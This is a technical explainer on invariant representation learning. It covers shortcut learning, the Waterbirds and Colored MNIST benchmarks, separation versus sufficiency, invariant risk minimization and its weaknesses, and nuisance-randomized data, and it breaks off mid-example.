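# Learning representations that are invariant to nuisance attributes conditional on the label

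## Labels, nuisances and correlations that change

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as the name of the animal in it. Most such classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they can rely on anything in those examples that correlates with the label. If nearly all the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, green pixels predict cows well in that collection but poorly in photographs taken on a beach. One line of research tries to prevent such failures by controlling the network's representation of the input, which is a list of numbers computed by one of its inner layers. Training pushes this representation to hold no information about the background beyond what the label already implies. Researchers who study discrimination use the same mathematics, with a patient's sex or an applicant's race in place of the background.

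X is the input, Y is the label, and Z is the nuisance, an attribute whose link with the label may change between training and use. The representation r(X) is a function of the input alone, and the last part of the network predicts the label from r(X).

### Why training picks up the background

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the task of telling cows from penguins in photographs. Cows mostly appear on grass and penguins near snow, but either animal can appear elsewhere. Here the label Y is the animal, X is the photograph and the nuisance Z is the background.

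The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the network parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how bad the prediction is on one example. Suppose that cows and penguins are equally common, that nine cows in ten stand on grass and that nine penguins in ten stand on snow. A blurred photograph shows an animal on grass, with an outline that is three times as likely for a penguin as for a cow whatever the background. The grass gives odds of 9 to 1 for a cow and the outline gives 3 to 1 against, so together they give 3 to 1 for a cow. With the usual logarithmic loss, "cow, 75%" is the best possible answer on data of this kind, and a classifier that ignores the grass does worse.

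That accounts for the blurred photographs, but in most photographs the animal is clearly visible, and a classifier could in principle get everything right without using the grass. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, asked why ERM uses the shortcut even then. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input coordinates. One coordinate equalled the label exactly, another agreed with it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where the large coordinate agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

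Their explanation is based on margins, which measure how far each example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. When a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly, gradient training moves towards the rule with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. A large shortcut coordinate needs only a small weight to contribute to that margin. It points to the wrong class in only a hundred or so examples, few enough for the model to fit using the noise coordinates, and that memorized noise is useless on new data. The proof covers linear models where the shortcut is large enough and has few exceptions, but the same dependence appeared when they trained neural networks.

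Backgrounds often cover much of an image, and a feature's size can affect how heavily a network relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it. They trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square, with both shapes' colours correlated with the label. When the circle covered more pixels, the network relied too heavily on it, even if its colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

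LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network on a task where the true rule combines two coordinates and a third coordinate usually agrees with the label. The network learns the third coordinate first and exponentially fast, which hinders learning of the true rule. With about as much data as would suffice to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut, accuracy on the exceptions, where the third coordinate disagrees with the label, tends to zero as the dimension grows. The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero. When that share stays constant, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

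### Why held-out data hides it

The standard check on a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data and measure accuracy there. But that part contains the same correlations as the training data, such as cows appearing on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are always at the other two corners. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position score equally well on any held-out sample from that source. The two rules can be distinguished only on pictures with the positions changed, and on those the network's accuracy fell to chance.

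Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the gap with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of animals in images taken by the same cameras on other days, and 41% in images from new locations. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these errors to 8% and 20%, but did not close the gap. The mix of species was similar in the two sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the difference.

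A more controlled version is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. Its training set has 4,795 images, and Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list how they divide:

| | Land background | Water background |
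|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images. Each cell of the table is a group, a combination of label and nuisance, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average can be high even when accuracy on one group is low because it conventionally weights each group by its share of the training data. A classifier that got 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong would lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

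Worst-group accuracy for ERM varies with the training recipe (Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9%), and some of the labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. These errors are a reason not to give much weight to small differences between methods.

Larger and more varied training data has not removed the problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models trained on images paired with text, on Waterbirds without further training. Both had worst-group accuracy of about 51%, roughly what guessing between two classes would give, against averages of 74.5% and 72.4%. However, on a benchmark of dog breeds against varied backgrounds, Roder and Schweighofer found that CLIP often beat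 models trained for the task. They attribute this to CLIP's training data, which has many dog pictures and no strong link between breed and background.

### Conditional independence

To say precisely what it would mean for a representation not to use the background, one needs the idea of conditional independence. Two quantities A and B are independent given a third, C, if for anyone who already knows C, learning B changes nothing about the chances of A. The notation is A ⟂ B | C, and the definition is

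p(a | b, c) = p(a | c)

for all values that can occur together. An equivalent form is p(a, b | c) = p(a | c) p(b | c).

Take 1,000 imaginary photographs with the proportions used above, and let r(X) be a simple detector that reports whether it has found four legs.

| Animal (Y) | Background (Z) | Four legs found | Not found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| Cow | Snow | 40 | 10 | 80% |
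| Penguin | Grass | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Penguin | Snow | 45 | 405 | 10% |

The detector finds four legs in 80% of the cow pictures and, mistakenly, in 10% of the penguin pictures, whichever background they have, so r(X) ⟂ Z | Y. Without conditioning on the label, r(X) and Z are dependent, because the detector finds four legs in 365 of the 500 pictures on grass (73%) and in 85 of the 500 on snow (17%). The detector doesn't respond to the grass itself. The rates differ because more of the pictures on grass show cows.

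By contrast, a detector of green pixels that fires on 95% of grass pictures and 5% of snow pictures, whatever the animal, fails the condition because its output depends on the background even among pictures of cows. Changing which variables must be independent, or what they are conditioned on, gives a different condition with different consequences.

### The nuisance-varying family and overlap

A guarantee that a classifier will work in new conditions needs a statement of which conditions. The 2021 paper by Puli and colleagues supplies one in the form of a nuisance-varying family, a set of distributions that all factor as

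p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) p_D(z | y) p(x | y, z)

where D names the member of the family: one country's photographs, say, or one year's. Two factors carry no subscript and stay fixed. One is p(y), the share of each label. The other is p(x | y, z), the way a given animal on a given background turns into a photograph. Only p_D(z | y), how often each animal appears on each background, may differ between members.

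Suppose the classifier for the blurred photograph is trained on the member where nine cows in ten stand on grass, then tested on another where only one cow in ten does and nine penguins in ten do. The outline still favours a penguin by 3 to 1, since p(x | y, z) has not changed, but the grass now favours a penguin by 9 to 1. The correct odds are therefore 27 to 1 for a penguin, yet the classifier that was optimal in training still returns "cow, 75%". In a member where both animals are equally likely to stand on grass (the case p⊥, on which much of the theory rests), the outline alone determines the odds, which are 3 to 1 for a penguin.

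The link between label and nuisance can change for ordinary reasons. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. First, an unobserved common cause may influence both. For example, if book reviewers are more positive than clothing reviewers, and book buyers also click "helpful" more readily, then positive reviews and helpful votes go together as long as books make up the same share of the data. Second, the link may come from selection. A dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews might contain only the best horror films but nearly all romantic comedies, which would link genre to rating.

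The family holds p(y) and p(x | y, z) fixed, so it excludes changes such as cows becoming rarer, which alters p(y), or a new type of camera, which alters p(x | y, z). Veitch and colleagues also hold p(y) fixed, because changing it alters a predictor's expected loss even when no spurious link exists. Beery and colleagues' new locations have backgrounds that never occurred in training, so results about the family do not apply to them directly, although the failure looks much the same.

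A model cannot learn from training data about a combination of label and nuisance that the data lacks. Overlap is the condition that every combination that can occur in use also occurs in training. For the training distribution, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, require p(y, z) to be positive wherever p(y)p(z) is positive, where y is the label and z is the nuisance. If both animals and both backgrounds occur, all four pairings must occur, however rarely.

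Roder and Schweighofer tested what happens when bird and background always match, by deleting the 240 Waterbirds images in which they don't. Worst-group accuracy under ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. A method that retrains the network's last layer on group-balanced data fell from 90.7% to 15.1%, which is unsurprising, since there were no longer four groups to balance. Their own method still reached about 92%, but it uses outside information. A second network, trained on 287 images with the bird's position marked, cuts out the birds and pastes them onto other backgrounds to create the missing combinations.

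### Which way the causes run

In the family, the label and the nuisance together produce the input, an assumption that suits some prediction tasks better than others. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls a task causal if the input causes the label and anticausal if the label causes the input. Its example of an anticausal task is recognizing handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7.

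Diagnosis from an X-ray is anticausal because pneumonia changes the lungs, which changes the image. *Initial Results for Pairwise Causal Discovery Using Quantitative Information Flow* (2022) similarly points out that images do not cause cancer. The nuisance here may be the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospital systems, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia. It did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data.

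Veitch and colleagues use product reviews as an example of a causal task. X is the text of the review, Y is the number of "helpful" votes and Z is the sentiment. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the votes. Predicting the star rating of a film review is anticausal if Y is the rating the reviewer had in mind, because the opinion comes first and shapes the text. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies language tasks in the same way. Predicting an annotation that somebody later adds to a text is causal, while inferring a hidden property that gave rise to the text is anticausal. Machine translation datasets often mix the two.

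The causal direction suggests what will stay fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism from cause to effect does not depend on how common each cause is. A disease marks the lungs in the same way whether it is rare or widespread, so in an anticausal task it is reasonable to hold p(x | y, z) fixed while the hospitals change. In the review task, it is natural to assume that how readers respond to a text stays fixed, but p(x | y, z) may change when different people read and vote.

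### Changing the data or constraining the representation

One remedy is to reweight or resample the data. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for rare combinations of animal and background, so the few cows on snow count as much as they would if the two were unrelated. Resampling has a similar effect, because it draws rare combinations more often or discards some of the common ones.

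The other remedy constrains the representation by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty grows as r(X) becomes more informative about Z, either among examples with the same label or in data where the label and nuisance are no longer correlated. The network then has to find features that predict the animal while keeping the penalty low. Makar and colleagues use both remedies together.

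Both usually require recorded values of Z for the training examples, but neither requires them at test time. Sagawa and colleagues assume a known group for every training example and none at test time. Makar and colleagues note that such labels often exist as metadata of the training set but are often missing when the model is used. For example, a research team may know which hospital produced each of its X-rays, while a clinic that runs the finished model supplies only the X-ray. Z may also be missing from the training data. Puli and colleagues observe that datasets rarely record the details of how a hospital takes its X-rays, though networks easily detect the traces those details leave in the image.

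## Three independence conditions and how they differ

A penalty meant to keep the nuisance out of a representation needs an exact statement of what "out" means. Researchers use three, all of them independence conditions on the label Y, the nuisance Z and the representation r(X):

- Marginal independence, r(X) ⟂ Z: the distribution p(r | z) is the same for every value of the nuisance.
- Separation, r(X) ⟂ Z | Y: for each label, p(r | y, z) is the same for every value of the nuisance.
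- Sufficiency, Y ⟂ Z | r(X): for each value of the representation, p(y | r, z) is the same for every value of the nuisance.

Suppose someone has the numbers r(X) computed from a photograph, but not the photograph. Under marginal independence, the numbers don't help them guess the background. Under separation, which the detector of four legs satisfied, the numbers can help them guess the background, but only by giving information about the animal. Under sufficiency, also learning the background wouldn't help them guess the animal.

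The phrase "invariant conditional on the label" describes separation, while "the label is independent of the nuisance given the representation" describes sufficiency. People often confuse the two, partly because the literature uses "invariant" for both. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) uses it for separation, while *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a form of sufficiency. It is safer to check which distribution a method tries to equalize. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) sorts methods by whether they match p(r), p(r | y) or p(y | r) across data sources, which correspond to the three conditions in the order above.

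When these conditions apply to a model's predictions, fairness researchers call them demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024, *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*). Some authors reserve these names for weaker versions that are easier to measure. For example, Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, define separation on the whole distribution of predicted probabilities, but measure equalized odds by comparing averages. Equal averages can still lead to unequal treatment. Suppose that among patients with pneumonia, a model gives every man a probability of 0.6, half the women 0.3 and the other half 0.9. Both averages are 0.6, but a clinic that treats everyone above 0.5 would treat all of these men and only half of these women.

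### A binary example

Let Y be a fair coin that takes the values 0 and 1. The nuisance Z equals Y 90% of the time. The input also contains a core feature C, which equals Y 75% of the time, independently of Z given Y. These strengths match those in the blurred photograph, with C as the outline and Z as the background. In 400 cases with exactly these proportions, the labels divide as follows:

| Core feature (C) | Nuisance (Z) | Cases with Y = 1 | Cases with Y = 0 | Share with Y = 1 |
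|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 135 | 5 | 96.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 135 | 3.6% |

The representation one would want, r = C, fails marginal independence, because C is 1 in 140 of the 200 cases with Z = 1 (70%) but in only 60 of the 200 with Z = 0 (30%). It satisfies separation. Among cases with Y = 1, C is 1 in 75% of cases both when Z = 1 (135 of 180) and when Z = 0 (15 of 20), and among cases with Y = 0, C is 1 in 25% of cases for either value of Z. It fails sufficiency, because the probability of Y = 1 given C = 1 is 0.75 overall, but 0.964 when Z = 1 and 0.25 when Z = 0.

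The representation r = Z, which contains only the nuisance, fails marginal independence and separation. It trivially satisfies sufficiency, because Z adds no information once r is known. The representation r = (C, Z) satisfies sufficiency for the same reason.

| Representation | Marginal independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | fails | holds | fails |
| Z | fails | fails | holds |
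| (C, Z) | fails | fails | holds |

A representation can satisfy sufficiency in the training data and still contain the nuisance. A classifier that predicts Y from Z is right 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time on data where Z equals Y in 10% of cases. Adding C doesn't change its predictions, because the more likely label equals Z in all four rows of the first table. A classifier that uses only C is right 75% of the time on both kinds of data, even though C is the only representation here that fails sufficiency.

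Ordinary training already tends to produce sufficiency. The ideal output of ERM is the probability p(y | x), which reflects everything the input reveals about the label. If the nuisance is visible in the input, as a background is, then providing it separately adds no information about the label. A penalty that enforced sufficiency on the training distribution would therefore barely change a well-trained shortcut classifier.

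None of the three representations satisfies marginal independence, and in this example no useful representation does. If the input contains only C and Z, the only non-constant representation that satisfies it is whether C and Z agree. They agree 70% of the time whatever Z is, but when they agree, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even a representation that detected the label perfectly (r = Y) would fail, because it would equal 1 in 90% of cases with Z = 1 and in 10% of cases with Z = 0.

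Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about methods that match p(r) across two sources of data. Suppose that half the cases in one source are positive and nine tenths in the other. A classifier built on matched representations must give positive answers equally often in both. If it makes no mistakes on the first source, it gives a positive answer half the time on the second, and so gets at most 60% right there. (The paper puts the ceiling at 20%, which appears to be a slip.)

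### Why separation and sufficiency rarely hold together

The core feature C would fail sufficiency with other numbers too. Before C is observed, the odds of Y = 1 are 9 to 1 when Z = 1 and 1 to 9 when Z = 0. Separation guarantees that observing C = 1 multiplies both odds by the same factor, here 3, so they remain different. A representation that satisfies separation therefore cannot satisfy sufficiency while the label and the nuisance are correlated.

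The result extends to any number of labels, provided that every combination of label, nuisance and representation value has positive probability. Suppose that both conditions hold. One can write p(y, r | z) in two ways:

p(y, r | z) = p(r | y, z) p(y | z) = p(r | y) p(y | z), by separation

p(y, r | z) = p(y | r, z) p(r | z) = p(y | r) p(r | z), by sufficiency

Set the two right-hand sides equal and divide by p(r | y), which is positive by assumption. By Bayes' rule, p(y | r) / p(r | y) equals p(y) / p(r), so

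p(y | z) = p(r | z) p(y) / p(r)

Summing both sides of the equation over all labels gives 1 = p(r | z) / p(r), so p(r | z) = p(r). Substituting this back into the equation gives p(y | z) = p(y), so the label and the nuisance must be independent.

The assumption about combinations matters because a perfect detector, r = Y, never gives r = 1 when Y = 0, and so satisfies both conditions however strongly the label and nuisance are correlated. Near-perfect detectors come less close to satisfying them than one might expect. If C equalled Y 99% of the time, observing C = 1 would multiply the odds by 99. The probability of Y = 1 would then be 0.999 with Z = 1 and 0.917 with Z = 0, so the nuisance would still carry information about the label on the rare combinations.

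The other solution is to change the data so that Y and Z are independent. The starting odds are then even for both values of Z, and C also satisfies sufficiency. This is why some methods impose sufficiency under p⊥ instead of in the training data.

Marginal independence is no easier to combine with the other conditions. If it holds together with sufficiency, Y and Z must be independent, even for a perfect detector, because averaging p(y | r) over the same distribution of r gives the same p(y) for every z. If it holds together with separation and there are only two labels, either Y and Z are independent or the representation is useless for predicting the label. With three labels, both conditions can hold without either consequence. Suppose the animals are cows, penguins and ducks, and the background is related only to which of the two birds appears. A detector that recognizes cows perfectly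 and does not distinguish the birds then satisfies both conditions.

### What a classifier on top inherits

These conditions apply to an inner layer of a network, but users see only the final prediction. If r(X) satisfies separation, so does anything computed from r(X) alone, including predicted probabilities, yes-or-no decisions at any threshold, and the outputs of a new last layer trained for another purpose. For any function g, the probability that g(r) takes some value, given y and z, is the sum of p(r | y, z) over all the r that g maps to that value. Under separation, none of these terms depends on z, so the sum doesn't either. The same argument works for marginal independence.

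Predictions can satisfy separation even when the representation does not. For example, a network could encode both C and Z in its inner layer but use only C in its last layer. Retraining the last layer on correlated data could then make the predictions depend on Z again. This is a reason to constrain the representation if other people will build on it, and Schrouff and colleagues consider fairness conditions on representations with such uses in mind.

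Sufficiency is more fragile because it can hold for a representation but fail for a function of it. For example, it holds for (C, Z) but not for C. Replacing r with the full posterior does preserve sufficiency. With two labels, the posterior is given by the probability s = p(Y = 1 | r), and with more labels it is the whole list of probabilities. In the two-label case, among cases with the same s and z, the share with Y = 1 is an average of p(Y = 1 | r, z). Under sufficiency, each term equals p(Y = 1 | r) = s, so the average is s whatever the value of z.

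Applying a threshold to s can destroy sufficiency. Take the posterior based on (C, Z), whose four values are in the first table, and suppose a screening programme flags everyone with a probability of at least 20%. It flags all 200 cases with Z = 1, of which 180 (90%) are positive, and 60 cases with Z = 0, of which 15 (25%) are positive. What a flag implies about the label now depends on Z, although each probability was correct. With a threshold of 50%, the decision happens to coincide with Z, so sufficiency holds again, but trivially. Anyone claiming that a model satisfies sufficiency should therefore specify whether they mean its probabilities or its decisions.

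### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation without recording the nuisance. They assume that the training data comes from several known sources, called environments, such as collections of photographs from different countries. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Shuffling the two collections together discards the evidence that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

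Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation r and a classifier w on top of it that minimize the total loss over the environments, subject to a constraint: w must be the best possible classifier on r in every environment separately. For the squared and logarithmic losses, the best classifier returns the average label given the representation. The constraint therefore amounts to

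E[Y | r(X) = h] is the same in every environment

for each value h that occurs in all of them. With a binary label the average determines the whole distribution, so this is sufficiency with the environment in place of Z. With other labels it is weaker, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that several later methods require the whole of p(y | r) to match.

Replacing Z with the environment removes the trivial solution. Suppose that Z equals Y 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while C equals Y 75% of the time in both. Then p(Y = 1 | Z = 1) is 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so the constraint rules out r = Z. It also rules out r = (C, Z), because p(Y = 1 | C = 1, Z = 1) is 0.964 in the first and 0.923 in the second. It allows r = C, because p(Y = 1 | C = 1) is 0.75 in both. However, the trivial solution can return if the input reveals which environment it came from,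 as a hospital's metal token on an X-ray does. A representation that includes the token never takes the same value in two hospitals, so the constraint can't rule it out.

This example uses the numbers from Colored MNIST, the dataset on which Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM. They labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was below 5, and flipped a quarter of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green, so that the colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

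| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No classifier that ignores colour can beat 75%, so IRM came fairly close. But the comparison favours IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the settings for IRM were chosen partly by performance in the test environment, while those for ERM were arbitrary.

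Arjovsky and colleagues remark that a method based on separation, which matches p(r | y) across environments, could in principle have done equally well here, because the labels and digit shapes have the same frequencies in every environment. It would fail if the mix of digits changed. When p(y | x) is fixed and only the frequency of each input varies, the raw input satisfies IRM's constraint, but p(x | y) changes. They show that for almost every pair of such environments, matching p(r | y) rules out every informative representation.

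### Whether the penalty achieves it

The constraint in IRM is too hard to optimize directly, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. In practice people use a substitute called IRMv1. The network's output r(x) is now the prediction itself, and the classifier on top shrinks to a single number w, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. Training minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(r) + λ (dRₑ(w·r)/dw at w = 1)² ]

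where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. This is a much weaker test than the original. IRM compares environments at every value of the representation, whereas IRMv1 imposes one equation per environment. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some predictors that depend on the nuisance could pass it.

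Kamath and colleagues showed that a predictor with zero penalty can still depend on the nuisance. They used the binary example with labels of −1 and +1, the squared loss and unlimited data. With the error rates of Colored MNIST, requiring the penalty to be zero correctly gives a predictor that uses only the core feature, C. They then lowered the error rate of C to 10% and set that of the nuisance, Z, to 20% in one environment and 25% in the other. The ideal predictor still ignores Z and returns 0.8 when C is 1. But the zero-penalty predictor with the lowest training loss returns 0.96 when C and Z are both 1, and 0.29 when C is 1 and Z is −1. ERM returns 0.94 and 0.45 for the same inputs, so the penalty made the model depend more on the nuisance. In a test environment where Z is wrong 90% of the time, the loss was 0.18 for the ideal predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the penalized predictor.

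Adding more environments of the same kind would not help, because the penalty's equation for these predictors is linear in the error rate of Z. A predictor that satisfies it at two error rates therefore satisfies it at all of them. Yet the probability that IRM was meant to hold constant still varies. When C and Z are both 1, the probability of a positive label is 97.3% in one training environment, 96.4% in the other and 50% in the test environment.

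The same problem appeared in milder form with neural networks. In 100 training runs with random settings, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST, but the two did about equally badly on a version with the new error rates. When the test environment is unknown, the only valid way to choose among the runs is by performance in the training environments, and this picked an IRMv1 model that did worse than a constant prediction even on the original dataset. Sampling noise can also make IRMv1 fail. Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates in a solvable problem by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might, and enforcing the penalty exactly then produced the constant predictor. A moderate λ avoids this, but there is no principled way to choose it.

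Some of IRM's problems come from its invariance principle rather than the penalty used to enforce it. Even when p(y | r) matches across environments, the distribution of r can differ, so a predictor's loss can still vary. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features that each satisfy IRM's constraint exactly in every environment. IRM selects the feature that does better in the training environments but worse elsewhere, rather than the one that gives the same loss everywhere.

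Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the input mixes stable features with environmental ones, whose relation to the label varies. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than environmental dimensions. Otherwise, the solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right one. Photographs may vary in hundreds of such dimensions, and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct sources. For non-linear mixtures, they construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRMv1 objective and behaves almost identically to the right one on training data, but matches ERM on nearly all inputs from sufficiently different environments. If the correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. They do not prove that training would find this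 predictor.

One can check whether a trained model has the property IRM is designed to produce by measuring its calibration in each environment. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 75%, three quarters are positive. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) observes that calibration in every environment is a form of invariance that standard tools can measure. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) measured the calibration of several variants of IRM and found that some were much more evenly calibrated across environments than others, even where their accuracy on new environments was similar. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a method has achieved sufficiency.

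Results on natural data have been modest. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on text from changing sources, cites a study in which IRM improved little on ERM in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, say that invariance methods of all three types often do worse than ERM on modern benchmarks, and suggest that their strong assumptions may not hold in practice. IRM, for example, assumes that the unwanted correlation differs between the training environments, an assumption that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes as crucial. If cows stood on grass in 90% of the pictures from both countries, grass would satisfy IRM's constraint just as well as the animal's shape.

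## Decoupling label and nuisance: uncorrelating representations

IRM needs several sources of data in which the link between cows and grass differs. A single source can be enough if the background of every training photograph is recorded. We can then work out what the data would look like if animals and backgrounds were independent, and require sufficiency in that data instead of in the training data.

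The 2021 paper by Puli and colleagues builds its theory on this step. It defines the nuisance-randomized distribution as

p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) p(y) p(z)

where p(y) and p(z) are the frequencies of the labels and the nuisances in the training data. To draw a photograph from p⊥, pick an animal, pick a background without regard to the animal, and photograph the one on the other. The last step uses the same p(x | y, z) as every member of the nuisance-varying family, so p⊥ differs from the training distribution only in which animals go with which backgrounds. Reweighting the training examples is one way to approximate it.

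A representation r is uncorrelating if the label Y and the nuisance Z are independent given r(X) under p⊥, written Y ⟂ Z | r(X). The uncorrelating set contains all such representations. The prediction is p⊥(y | r(x)), the probability of each label given the representation in the randomized data, so the classifier on top of the representation also has to come from p⊥.

### Why the condition refers to p⊥

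In the binary example with the core feature C and the nuisance Z, the representation r = Z satisfied sufficiency in the training data but failed when the link between Z and the label reversed. Under p⊥, r = Z still satisfies sufficiency, for the same trivial reason, but it no longer helps predict the label, because half the cases have the label 1 whether Z is 1 or 0. A classifier fitted to r under p⊥ therefore returns 50% for every case, which is useless but does no harm.

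The table gives each classifier's accuracy on two members of the family, one where Z equals Y in 90% of cases and one where Z equals Y in 10%.

| Representation | Separation | Uncorrelating | Classifier fitted to training data | Classifier fitted to p⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | holds | yes | 75% and 75% | 75% and 75% |
| Z | fails | yes | 90% and 10% | 50% and 50% |
| (C, Z) | fails | yes | 90% and 10% | 75% and 75% |

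In the bottom row, the representation (C, Z) contains the full nuisance, but the classifier fitted to p⊥ does not use it, because in randomized data Z adds nothing to C for predicting the label. The protection depends on both the representation and the classifier. Retraining the last layer on correlated data brings back the 90% and 10% figures.

Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, prefer separation. They object that a representation satisfying Y ⟂ Z | r(X) may capture nuisance information that harms prediction on new data. This is a fair criticism of sufficiency in the training data, but they omit that Puli and colleagues require sufficiency under p⊥, where the nuisance alone does not predict the label.

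### How separation and the uncorrelating condition are related

Separation is the stricter condition, as a short proof shows. Since r is a function of the input, summing p(x | y, z) over all the inputs that r maps to the same value gives p(r | y, z). p(x | y, z) is the same in every member of the family, so p(r | y, z) is too. Separation requires that p(r | y, z) does not vary with z. If this holds in one member where every label occurs with every value of the nuisance, it holds in all such members, and under p⊥.

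Under the overlap condition, as Bounos and colleagues point out, enforcing separation in the training data is enough, and p(r | y) is then the same in every other member of the family. Without overlap, for example if the training data contains no cows on snow, a representation could satisfy separation for cows while still responding to the grass.

Under p⊥, separation is equivalent to joint independence, written (Y, r(X)) ⟂ Z, which means that the label and the representation taken as a pair carry no information about the nuisance. Suppose that separation holds. Then

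p⊥(y, r | z) = p⊥(y | z) p(r | y, z) = p(y) p(r | y)

and the right-hand side does not contain z. The first factor simplifies because Y and Z are independent under p⊥, the second because of separation. In the other direction, if p⊥(y, r | z) does not depend on z, dividing it by p⊥(y | z) = p(y) gives p(r | y, z), which then can't depend on z either.

Joint independence implies the uncorrelating condition, because

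p⊥(y | r, z) = p⊥(y, r | z) / p⊥(r | z) = p⊥(y, r) / p⊥(r) = p⊥(y | r)

Given overlap, every representation that satisfies separation in the training data is uncorrelating. The converse is false. For example, r = Z is uncorrelating, but it violates separation because p(r | y, z) changes with z.

An uncorrelating representation may not be marginally independent of the nuisance under p⊥. If it is, then p⊥(y, r | z) = p⊥(y | r) p⊥(r), so the label and representation are jointly independent of the nuisance. Separation is therefore the uncorrelating condition plus r(X) ⟂ Z under p⊥. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025), which extends the method to learning many related tasks at once, adds marginal independence to exclude representations that pass the conditional test by encoding only the nuisance.

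Marginal independence was a poor requirement in the training data because the label carried information about the nuisance, so even a perfect detector of the label failed it. This objection doesn't apply under p⊥, where the label and the nuisance are independent.

### Features that mix the label and the nuisance

When each part of the input depends on the label or on the nuisance but never on both, like an outline and a background, an ordinary classifier can be trained on the whole input using randomized data, without constraining the representation. Under p⊥, the parts that depend only on the nuisance contain no information about the label, so the ideal classifier p⊥(y | x) ignores them.

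Other inputs contain entangled features, which depend on the label and the nuisance together. The brightness of an animal's coat in a photograph, for instance, depends on both the animal and the light. Puli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a family in which the label is a number:

- y ~ N(0, 1)
- z ~ N(ay, 0.5)
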